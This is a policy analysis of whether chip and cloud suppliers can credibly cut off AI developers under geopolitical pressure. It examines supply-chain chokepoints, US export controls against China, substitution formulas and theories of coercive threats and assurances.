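# Whether chip and cloud suppliers will cut off AI developers under geopolitical pressure

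## What is withheld, who decides, and what must hold for a cut-off to work

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards takes more. The processing power of these chips is called compute. An AI developer (any organisation that trains models or runs them at scale) either buys chips for its own data centres or rents compute from a company that owns some. Either way, it depends on a small group of suppliers. A supplier can withhold compute, which means refusing to sell, ship, service or rent it, either by choice or because a government with authority over it orders it to. The United States has withheld chips from Chinese firms by law since 2019, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of the machines that make them. It is much less clear when a cut-off, or the threat of one, changes what a developer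 or its government does, especially if the developer's country has a powerful ally.

Governments restrict compute because it is easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can deny a buyer advanced chips, and regulators can count the operations a chip performs. Data and algorithms are harder to detect, withhold and measure.

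### The supply chain

The first stage of making an AI chip is design, and American companies do nearly all of it. Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4%, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Based on the late-2025 shipments in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, AMD and Amazon each had about 5% and China's Huawei had about 3%. Nvidia's share of data-centre chip revenue is higher, at 81%, according to the market researcher IDC's figure in Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*. This is probably because Google keeps many of its chips for its own data centres.

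Most of these designers own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to order, usually TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares include contract chips for phones, power supplies and other uses, so they understate TSMC's hold on AI chips. China's three largest foundries together had about 8.5%, down from 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). The comparison comes from a Taiwanese diplomat, who has reason to favor it, but he used TrendForce's numbers. He attributes the decline to China mostly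 adding capacity for older kinds of chip while demand has grown for the newest.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, dominate the market. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, gives them 50% and 33% of sales respectively in the second quarter of 2026, though the bank Bernstein estimates from export statistics that Samsung has since moved ahead. Micron, an American firm, is the only other large maker. China has got further with ordinary memory. Its leading maker, CXMT, held 9% of the world market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

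The factories depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Extreme ultraviolet machines print the finest patterns, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. ASML also leads the market for older deep ultraviolet machines, which use a longer wavelength, followed by Nikon of Japan. A factory can print finer patterns with these older machines by exposing the same layer several times, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. Any cut-off at this stage therefore needs the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, which is why members of the US Congress have proposed the MATCH Act to bring allied controls into line with American ones.

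Assemblers then build the chips into servers. The main ones are Celestica and the Taiwanese firms Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). A chokepoint is a stage that few firms or states control and that a target cannot soon replace. Server assembly is a poor one because so many firms can do it. Servers matter more as a point where chips are diverted.

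The companies that rent out compute are at the end of the chain. Amazon had 26% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI accounts for only about a third of that market, so chip ownership is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

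Estimates of how far China has replaced foreign chips differ widely. TrendForce expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90% of the country's AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Yet Yeniçağ's *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi* (2026) cites an industry count in which Nvidia still led in the first half of the year, with 34% to Huawei's 28%. Both can be right only if Nvidia's sales collapsed after June or the two figures are based on different definitions of the market.

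### The legal tools

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need one. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest control starts.

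Until November 2026 the United States required licences for such chips in about 40 countries, and anywhere in the world for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Sales could still go ahead with a licence, and BIS approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

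The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people. Anyone selling them goods covered by US export law needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia says it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, before the law required it.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule gives a US agency some control over their sale. Under this rule, US law covers a good made abroad if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it depends on equipment that is. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC needs US government permission for some sales from Taiwan to third countries.

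BIS can also notify a single company that a given product or buyer now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, with no published rule or comment period. Nvidia and AMD each received one in August 2022 covering their best AI chips, about six weeks before the public rule.

All of these measures stop future deliveries. Refusing to service machines also hurts factories that already own them, because lithography and etching equipment needs spare parts, software updates and visiting engineers. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and American toolmakers pulled their staff out.

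Nobody can yet do the same to a chip in a data centre. Engineers have proposed hardware that would meter or halt a chip's computation, but Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. The owner of rented chips, however, can cut off a customer by closing the account. In May 2026, Tan (2026) noted in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese firms could still legally rent chips they could not legally buy. That began to change only with the remote-access rule of November 2026.

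### Turning points, 2019 to 2026

- May 2019: The United States puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- June 2019: The Dutch government lets ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China lapse.
- May 2020: BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips, and TSMC stops supplying the company that September.
- December 2020: SMIC joins the Entity List.
- April 2021: Seven Chinese supercomputing organisations join the list.
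- August 2022: BIS sends "is informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD.
- October 2022: The United States restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole.
- July to September 2023: Japanese and then Dutch controls on chipmaking machines take effect.
- October 2023: BIS closes the gap that let Nvidia sell chips designed to fall just under the limits, and adds Middle Eastern countries.
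- December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory for China.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence system for AI chips.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- September to November 2025: Washington extends its restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms, Beijing restricts rare earths, and both suspend the measures for a year.
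- December 2025: President Trump allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under licence.
- March 2026: The administration withdraws a planned replacement for the Diffusion Rule.
- November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect, with new licence requirements for five countries.
- December 2026: The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES cuts its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000 chips, citing the new controls and Google's rival chips.

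### Whose developers lose supply

Most of this record concerns Washington's actions against AI developers in a rival power, China. China is a large state with its own chip industry and the means to retaliate. By Tan's figure, it makes 93% of the world's magnets, and its restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in them, helped it win the 2025 suspension.

There is less evidence about developers in countries that merely have ties to a rival power. The November 2026 rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. But BIS wants to stop chips and computing power from reaching China through the five, so local developers are not its main targets. Their governments face more direct pressure. BIS has said that if they tolerate evasion,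 it may restrict imports, lower the country's export-control status, or add the foreign firms involved to the Entity List, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

China probably could not replace American supply to such countries for now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told Tom's Hardware that the alternative to American AI chips is currently no AI chips at all. Tan agrees that China has few chips to spare for export, but warns that heavy American demands could push Southeast Asia towards Chinese suppliers as more become available.

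A state can also withhold compute from an ally's developers or from its own. The Diffusion Rule came closest to doing this to allies because its licence requirement was worldwide, and partners and allies protested before the administration dropped it. The November 2026 rule still restricts some friendly countries' companies. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that eases dealings with foundries. Export law is of little use against domestic developers because, as Tan explains, a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even when the buyer is a foreign firm's subsidiary. A government that wanted to cut off its own developers would need another statute or a willing supplier. Some suppliers might have their own motives. Google, for example, designs chips, rents them out and trains models that compete with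 those of its customer Anthropic.

### The five conditions

Suppose a coalition, meaning a group of states acting together, tells a target to stop some activity or lose its compute. The case for expecting the target to give way rests on five premises:

1. Scarcity: the target cannot soon replace what it would lose from its own industry or stocks.
2. Credibility: the target believes that the coalition would carry out the threat if it refused, and would keep supplies flowing if it complied. This second belief is called assurance.
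3. A coalition that holds: no member breaks ranks to sell what the others withhold.
4. A third power that cannot undo the damage: the target's strong partner outside the coalition can neither replace the supplies (known as backfilling) nor punish the coalition until it relents.
5. Firms that comply: suppliers neither look away from smuggling nor withhold more than the law requires, which is over-compliance.

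A simple inequality shows how the premises work together. Let L be the target's loss if all supply stopped and nobody replaced it, and b the fraction of that loss that others make good. Let p be the chance of a cut-off if the target refuses, q the chance of one even if it complies, and V the value of what the coalition wants it to give up. Refusing costs the target p × L × (1 − b) on average. Complying costs V + q × L × (1 − b). So a calculating target complies when

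(p − q) × L × (1 − b) > V.

The target's loss from a cut-off, L, depends on how scarce the withheld supply is. Credibility raises p, the chance of a cut-off if the target refuses to concede, while a third power's threats against the coalition lower it. Assurance lowers q, the chance that the target is cut off even if it concedes. Over-compliance raises q because suppliers may stay away even after a concession, which leaves the target little reason to make one. Defecting allies, smugglers and a third power willing to supply the target all raise b, the share of the lost supply that others replace. If L is 100, p is 0.8, q is 0.2 and b is zero, the coalition can extract a concession worth up to 60. If others replace half the supply, the figure falls to 30.

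Nobody can measure these quantities well, and governments sometimes refuse out of pride or fear of looking weak at home. But the terms on the left of the inequality multiply, so the threat fails if any one of them fails completely, while a partial failure only reduces what the coalition can ask for. Smuggling is an example of partial failure. DIGITIMES estimates that Chinese customers account for 15–25% of Nvidia's data-centre business, counting illicit shipments, Chinese-owned data centres abroad and remote rental, compared with 2.2% in the company's published accounts.

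The inequality applies to coercion, where the coalition wants the target to change course. Much of American policy towards China has instead aimed at denial, which means slowing a rival down. Tan finds both motives in the debate over cloud compute, where some advocates want to keep computing power from China's military and others want something to bargain with. Denial does not require the target to believe anything, so it does not depend on credibility or assurance, but both coercion and denial require scarcity.

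## When an input is scarce enough for its loss to hurt

Scarcity is the first of the five premises, and market share is a poor guide to it. Nvidia takes four-fifths of data-centre chip revenue, but that share would give nobody much leverage if its customers could switch to another maker within a month. AMD and Google also make chips, but that does not help Nvidia's customers if the same government can stop all three companies from selling.

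### What counts as a chokepoint

*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) calls an input a choke point when one power controls a dominant share of it in the targeted economy and that economy would struggle to find alternatives. The share is measured against the target's own purchases and includes every supplier that the coalition applying the pressure can command. The difficulty of finding alternatives depends on the time allowed, since a country may be able to replace in ten years what it cannot replace in ten weeks. An exact claim that an input is a choke point must therefore include the input, the target, the coalition and the number of months the target has to find a replacement.

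According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), how long replacement takes depends on switching costs, qualification periods, inventories and the time needed to build new capacity. A developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's faces a switching cost because it has to rewrite or at least retest its software. A chip factory's qualification period is the months it spends testing a new machine before using it in production. The same work notes that ASML depends on specialised makers of optics and lasers, so one chokepoint can depend on another.

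Oil, by contrast, has a few very large exporters, but Farrell and Newman observe in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that the world market is diversified enough to have no single point of control. A buyer refused by one seller can therefore buy from another.

### Dependence as a source of power

The modern study of this subject starts with Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Hirschman accepted that both sides gain from trade, but argued that the side with less to lose from a break can make demands of the other. He called this the influence effect, and coercion relies on it. Denial instead attacks what he called the supply effect, by which imports strengthen a country's economy and army.

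The trade balance between two countries is a poor guide to which of them has this power. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) examines Hirschman's hypothesis using world trade data and allows for buyers switching between suppliers of each input. It finds that eliminating the trade imbalance between two countries hardly changes the balance of power between them, which comes from the wider network of trade. China can therefore run a large surplus with the United States and still depend on it for AI chips.

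Farrell and Newman shifted the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Businesses tend to gather around a few hubs because hubs are cheap to use and other businesses already use them. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, served about 11,000 institutions by 2016. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate.

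A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. In their account, the United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT and expel banks from it. On the internet, the United States could gather information from its technology companies but had no legal means of making them cut other countries off. For chips, export licences and the foreign direct product rule give it those means. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, makes a related point about mineral refining, where a country holds the power and uses it through an export licence, whereas an ordinary monopolist would raise the price.

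The two effects apply to different parts of the compute supply chain. A chip seller has a strong chokepoint but mostly cannot track its chips after delivery, which is why estimates of smuggling vary so much. A cloud company can see how many chips each account uses and for how long, and it can close the account.

Farrell and Newman study finance and the internet in detail but offer only anecdotal evidence that supply chains behave the same way. A payment network is useful because other banks are on it, so a rival network has to attract many members at once, whereas a chip computes just as fast if nobody else owns one. Software habits give Nvidia some of the advantages of a network, but a country that wants to stop using its chips mainly faces an engineering and manufacturing problem, which it can work on alone.

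### Why a small alternative matters so much

Clayton and colleagues put numbers on dependence in their formal model, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). Its central formula is standard in trade economics. Suppose a buyer combines chips from several suppliers. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the buyer replaces one supplier's chips with another's: if one supplier's relative price rises by 1%, relative purchases from it fall by about s%. If s is the same for every pair of suppliers, the cost of one unit of useful chip supply is

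P = (a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s) + …)^(1/(1−s)),

where each p is a supplier's price and each a is a weight for how useful its chips are. Each supplier's term, divided by the whole sum, equals its share of the buyer's spending. Withholding deletes the coalition's terms. If they made up a share w of the total, the sum shrinks to (1 − w) of its former size, and the cost rises by the factor

(1 − w)^(−1/(s−1)).

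The table gives this factor for three values of s. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services. They give no value for AI chips, so the middle column is only an illustration.

| Share of supply lost (w) | s = 1.78 | s = 3 | s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 47 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 370 | 10 | 2.5 |

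In the middle column, when a coalition's share of supply falls from 99% to 90%, the cost increase it can cause falls from tenfold to about threefold. A further fall to 80% reduces it only from 3.2 times to 2.2. The coalition therefore loses most of its power when the first rival gains a foothold. Clayton and colleagues argue that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure a dominant power can apply if an alternative provider has a 10% market share. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014. They think it suffered less from the 2022 financial sanctions as a result.

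The formula covers only the foreign part of what a country buys, and home production reduces the harm from losing it. Suppose a country spends half its chip budget at home, s is 3 among foreign suppliers, and the elasticity between home and foreign chips is 1.5, following the paper's rule of halving the foreign figure. Losing 95% of its foreign supply then multiplies its overall chip cost by about 1.8, instead of 4.5 without home production.

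Other assumptions also make the formula understate the harm of losing AI chips. It holds the remaining suppliers' prices constant and assumes they can fill any order, but a chipmaker whose factories are full cannot take more orders. It also describes the medium run, after buyers have fully adjusted, and the paper leaves the time needed to build new capacity to future research. Finally, it treats suppliers as partial substitutes for one another, which works for Nvidia and AMD but not for a processor and its memory. A developer with plenty of processors and no high-bandwidth memory has no usable AI chips. So a country can replace most of its supply chain and still be exposed at the one stage it has not replaced.

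### What stops at once and what runs down

How fast a cut-off hurts depends on whether the coalition withholds a stock or a flow. Chips the target already owns are a stock and keep working, so the loss builds up as the target fails to expand. If a laboratory has 10,000 chips and planned to add 10,000 a year, a cut-off leaves it with half of its planned compute after one year and a third after two. A laboratory that only wanted to keep serving users at the present level would barely notice for some time.

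After a cut-off, chipmaking machines run down sooner than chips because they need parts and maintenance, while access to rented compute can end the same day. A developer that rents all its compute is therefore far more exposed to a sudden cut-off than one that owns its chips, even if both use the same hardware from the same company.

A target with advance warning can also build up stocks. The December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory should have hurt Huawei. *Silent Saboteurs*, a Rhodium Group analysis from early 2025, says Huawei's Ascend AI processors depended wholly on Korean memory. But the press reported the plan six months before it took effect, and Huawei used the time to build a stockpile that Rhodium Group thought might cover its 2025 production targets. The MATCH Act would give allied governments eight months to align their rules, according to a December 2026 analysis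 in Hindustan Times. Washington needs that time to keep its coalition together, but Chinese factories could use it to buy machines and spare parts.

They have done so before. Chinese firms accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. More than half of them therefore arrived after the Dutch began restricting the best of these machines.

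### How much China has replaced

China is the hardest test of scarcity because it has had the most reason, money and time to find substitutes. TrendForce forecasts that Chinese designs will take nearly 90% of the home market, but market share is a bad measure of replacement when somebody is withholding the competing product. If all foreign chips vanished tomorrow, Chinese chips would have 100% of the Chinese market even if Huawei made no extra processors. A better measure is how much computing power China can make, and Huawei had only about 3% of the AI computing power shipped worldwide in late 2025.

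The formula has the same problem. Using Nvidia's present share of the Chinese market as w would make China's loss from a total cut-off look small, but only because earlier restrictions have already reduced that share.

The main limit is manufacturing. SMIC makes Huawei's processors with repeated exposures on deep ultraviolet machines. TSMC and Samsung both briefly used this technique to make similar chips at scale before they switched to newer machines. But industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer come out usable, compared with the usual 80%. At that yield, a factory has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of usable chips.

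It is unclear whether the yield is still improving. In early 2025 Rhodium Group cited a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised the yield on its Ascend line from 20% to 40% within a year. The December 2026 estimate is also about 40%. Both figures are rough and come from unnamed people, but they could mean SMIC has stalled, and David Dai of Bernstein says that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. But SMIC has moved to a newer chip, the Ascend 950, and a new design may start with a lower yield.

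Memory was the tighter bottleneck when Rhodium Group wrote. China had no large-scale domestic source of high-bandwidth memory, and Washington had tightened limits on the tools for making it. SMIC was still producing Huawei's AI processors in late 2026, so Huawei has found memory somewhere, either from its stockpile, through smuggling or from Chinese makers. The source matters for future production because a working Chinese supplier could keep delivering memory after a stockpile ran out.

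Local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose steadily from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, by Bernstein's estimate. But this is an average over many kinds of machine, and a factory needs all of them. A Chinese etching machine does not help a factory that cannot get lithography machines, and SMIC still depends on imported ones for its AI chips.

Washington has found servicing the hardest part of the tool supply to cut off. When American toolmakers pulled out their engineers in October 2022, their foreign competitors had to remove only staff with American passports. As of early 2025, the Dutch and Japanese controls covered spare parts and upgrades but not servicing machines already installed. Toolmakers in those countries argued that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would quickly take over, and the companies would lose sight of what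 the factories were doing. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the coalition would give up a panopticon to use a chokepoint. The companies also had sales to protect, but their argument is reasonable.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

According to Rhodium Group, the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek has said that American export controls restrict its access to AI chips and significantly impede its progress. It still got enough hardware to train its V3 and R1 models, and it charged about 4% of OpenAI's price for access to a model comparable to o1.

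Both sides of the argument over export controls cite DeepSeek. Critics argued that R1 showed that scarcity had pushed a laboratory into more efficient methods, so withholding chips was futile. Rhodium Group found this unconvincing because laboratories with more chips can adopt the same methods and use their extra hardware to train larger models. DeepSeek's own complaint about the chip shortage supports Rhodium Group, since a company that had overcome the shortage would have little reason to keep calling it an impediment. But the complaint is not neutral evidence, because a laboratory may blame a shortage for falling behind and has good reason to be vague about any restricted chips it obtained.

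Other Chinese companies have talked more about their response than about the shortage. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyze earnings calls and analyst reports from large multinational firms, and found that Chinese firms had responded to the semiconductor controls by increasing research and development at home. Listed companies want to reassure investors, so their statements probably lean towards confidence, and the spending they describe may not produce a working substitute. Still, these statements are consistent with statements about a shortage, because Chinese companies can be short of chips now while investing heavily to avoid being short later.

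### Does withholding slow the target or speed up its replacements?

Opponents of tighter controls say that cutting off a target pushes it to rely less on foreign suppliers. Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that Washington's initial decision to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers appeared to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. In 2026 Hindustan Times made the same argument against the MATCH Act, adding that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told the newspaper that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, the machines would probably pass to a Chinese firm that could take them apart and hire ASML's local staff.

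Supporters mostly do not deny this. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that American policy had come to treat faster Chinese self-reliance as a given and an implicitly accepted downside. On this view, China will build its own industry regardless, and the aim is to keep it short of chips and foreign help in the meantime.

Simple arithmetic shows what they disagree about. Suppose the target would have imported 100 units of compute a year, and the cut-off makes its own annual output grow by an extra 20 units each year. After five years the extra output matches the lost imports, and after ten it has also made up the accumulated shortfall. But foreign chips keep getting better, so the lost imports would have grown too. If they had grown by 10 units a year, matching them would take ten years instead of five. If they had grown by 20 or more, the target would never catch up.

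The argument therefore depends on whether withholding speeds up domestic production by more than the foreign product improves. According to Rhodium Group, American officials expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips and later generations to widen the gap with China. The argument also depends on the time horizon, since people who accept the same forecasts can disagree about withholding if it sets China back over the next three years but leaves it stronger in fifteen.

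Another option is to keep selling so that the target never builds a large industry of its own. Alexander Capri, who lectures at the National University of Singapore's business school, told Tom's Hardware that Washington now aims partly to make other countries dependent on American technology rather than deny it to everyone. In a model by Clayton and colleagues, cheap exports keep foreign rivals small where production gets cheaper with scale, and the exporter can exploit that weakness later. But countries in the model anticipate this and subsidise domestic alternatives before any threat arrives. After ZTE and Huawei, Beijing is likely to do the same. Resuming sales may therefore do little to slow Chinese investment, because China is investing in response to the risk of a cut-off as much as to the cut-off itself.

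The existing evidence does not distinguish well between these positions. Bernstein's figure for local tool sales starts in 2021, only a year before the broad American controls, so it cannot show whether growth sped up because of them or was already under way. Comparing different kinds of tool would give better evidence. If Chinese suppliers gained ground much faster in the machines that the coalition restricted than in those it left alone, withholding probably accelerated replacement. Similar gains in both would suggest that the cause was Chinese industrial policy that would have happened anyway.

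The return of Nvidia's H200 to the Chinese market under licence is another test of how much China's chip industry depends on export controls. If Chinese companies buy fewer domestic processors whenever they can get American ones, the industry owes much of its growth to the controls. If they keep ordering from Huawei at the same rate, the industry no longer needs the controls. The number of licences is not enough to tell, because a buyer may leave an approval unused or buy both kinds of chip.

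The most useful figure for testing the claim that withholding slows China would be the total computing power that Chinese factories produce each year, counting only working chips with memory attached, compared with what China could have bought without the controls. Comparing yields on the machines that lost American servicing in 2022 with yields on those that Dutch and Japanese engineers still maintain would show how much the loss of service alone lowers yields. The Chinese factories have these records, and the foreign engineers who still visit probably know part of the answer.

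## When a threat to withhold is believed

A target that would suffer badly without foreign compute may still refuse to give way, because it can reasonably suspect that a government would rather threaten a cut-off than accept the harm to its own side. When Washington stopped Nvidia's sales of one chip to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. Later that year, Beijing responded to another American rule by restricting the rare earths that American factories need.

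### Why targets doubt threats that hurt the threatener

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat harms the threatener without winning the concession. A rational threatener will therefore back down, and a rational target will expect this. Schelling's solution was to give up the option of retreat. An army that burns the bridge behind it worsens its own position, which makes its vow to stand and fight more believable.

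Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop an adversary from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make it act or stop. Warning a government that its developers will lose chips if they start a dangerous training run is deterrence, while threatening to cut them off unless they shut down a run already under way is compellence. Compellence is usually harder. A deterring state can announce its line and wait, but a compelling state has to set a deadline, and a target that gives way does so in public.

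Economists call a related problem time inconsistency, which arises when the best plan to announce is no longer the best one when it is time to act. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government that wants to keep people off the plain announces that it will build no flood defences. But once people have built houses there, the defences are worth the money. Builders expect this, so they ignore the announcement. The same problem can arise with chip exports. A government may say it will never sell advanced chips to a rival, but once the rival starts building its own, selling begins to look like a way to keep it dependent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made roughly that argument in Washington for much of 2025.

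### A game with two moves

The target moves first and either concedes or refuses. If it refuses, the coalition either withholds compute or backs down. Withholding brings the coalition a benefit D, because a rival with less compute is a weaker rival, and a cost C in lost sales and retaliation. Backing down costs it K, which covers embarrassment at home and a weaker reputation abroad. After a refusal, then, withholding leaves the coalition with D − C and backing down leaves it with −K. It withholds if

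D + K > C.

Suppose the coalition would gain 6 from withholding (D), lose 10 from it (C), and lose nothing by backing down (K). Withholding would leave it 4 worse off, so it backs down if the target refuses. The target can work this out before it moves, so it refuses. Now suppose the legislature passes a law that requires the cut-off after a refusal, and the government would lose 5 in votes, lawsuits and standing by getting round it. K is now 5, and 6 + 5 is more than 10, so the coalition withholds after a refusal. A target that would lose more from the cut-off than from the concession therefore gives way.

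The law does not reduce the coalition's loss from a cut-off. If the target refuses anyway, out of pride or because it misjudges the law, the coalition loses 4, whereas without the law it would have lost nothing. With a concession worth 12 to the coalition, the law is worth having only if the chance that the target gives in is above one in four.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways of making a threat believable. A leader can tie his hands by creating a penalty that he suffers only if he backs down, as the law does in the game. Or he can sink costs by spending money now, whatever happens later, for example on mobilising troops. Sinking costs does not change the later choice, since a government that spends 3 today must still choose between −4 and zero tomorrow. It works only as a signal, because a government that cared little would not have spent the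 money. In Fearon's model leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely once the other side has refused.

It is less clear whether a public statement alone commits a government to its threat. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans think worse of a president who threatens force and backs down than of one who never made a threat. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined actual crises and concluded that leaders mostly avoid clear threats, and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. If they are right, K, the penalty for backing down, is usually small after a speech, and a government that wants a larger K needs a commitment that takes votes to undo.

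### The promise that goes with the threat

A coalition's threat to withhold is also credible if the coalition gains enough from denial. If D is 12 in the game above, the coalition will withhold even without a law. But then the target has reason to doubt that the coalition would keep supplying it, whatever it conceded.

Schelling observed in 1966 that a gunman who tells someone not to take another step gets what he wants only if the person believes that standing still is safe. Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that the power which makes a threat believable can also make it harder to believe the promise not to punish a target that complies. Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), a study of attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes, where the steps that strengthen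 a threat tend to weaken the promise. Chip bans could easily have the same problem. A politician who persuades a legislature to back a ban by describing the target as a permanent danger will find it hard to lift the ban when the target gives way on one point.

The inequality behind the five conditions contains this idea. Ignoring replacement supplies, the most a calculating target will concede is its loss from a cut-off multiplied by the difference between the chance of a cut-off if it resists and the chance if it complies. The table sets the loss at 100.

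| Chance of a cut-off if it resists | Chance if it complies | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Making the threat certain raises the concession from 20 to 50. Making the promise believable instead, without changing the threat, raises it to 60. A ban that applies whatever the target does gets no concession, however firmly the coalition enforces it.

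American promises of this kind have a poor recent history. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. Although international inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions. A government weighing an American offer about chips will probably remember this.

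A supplier's threat works better if the target believes that supply will continue when it complies. The supplier can make that promise more believable by delivering part of the supply in advance, since chips already running in the target's data centres are hard to take back. But a target with a large stock loses less from a later cut-off, so each shipment also weakens the threat. Rented compute avoids that problem because the supplier can stop or restore it at any time, but for the same reason it gives the target no security.

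### The record of economic sanctions

Chip cut-offs are too few and too recent to yield a success rate, so the nearest evidence comes from economic sanctions in general. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known collection of cases. It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target's policy moved in the desired direction, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both. By this test, about 34% of the roughly 200 episodes in the 2007 edition succeeded. The rate was about half where the sanctioning state wanted a modest change of policy, and about 30% where it wanted regime change.

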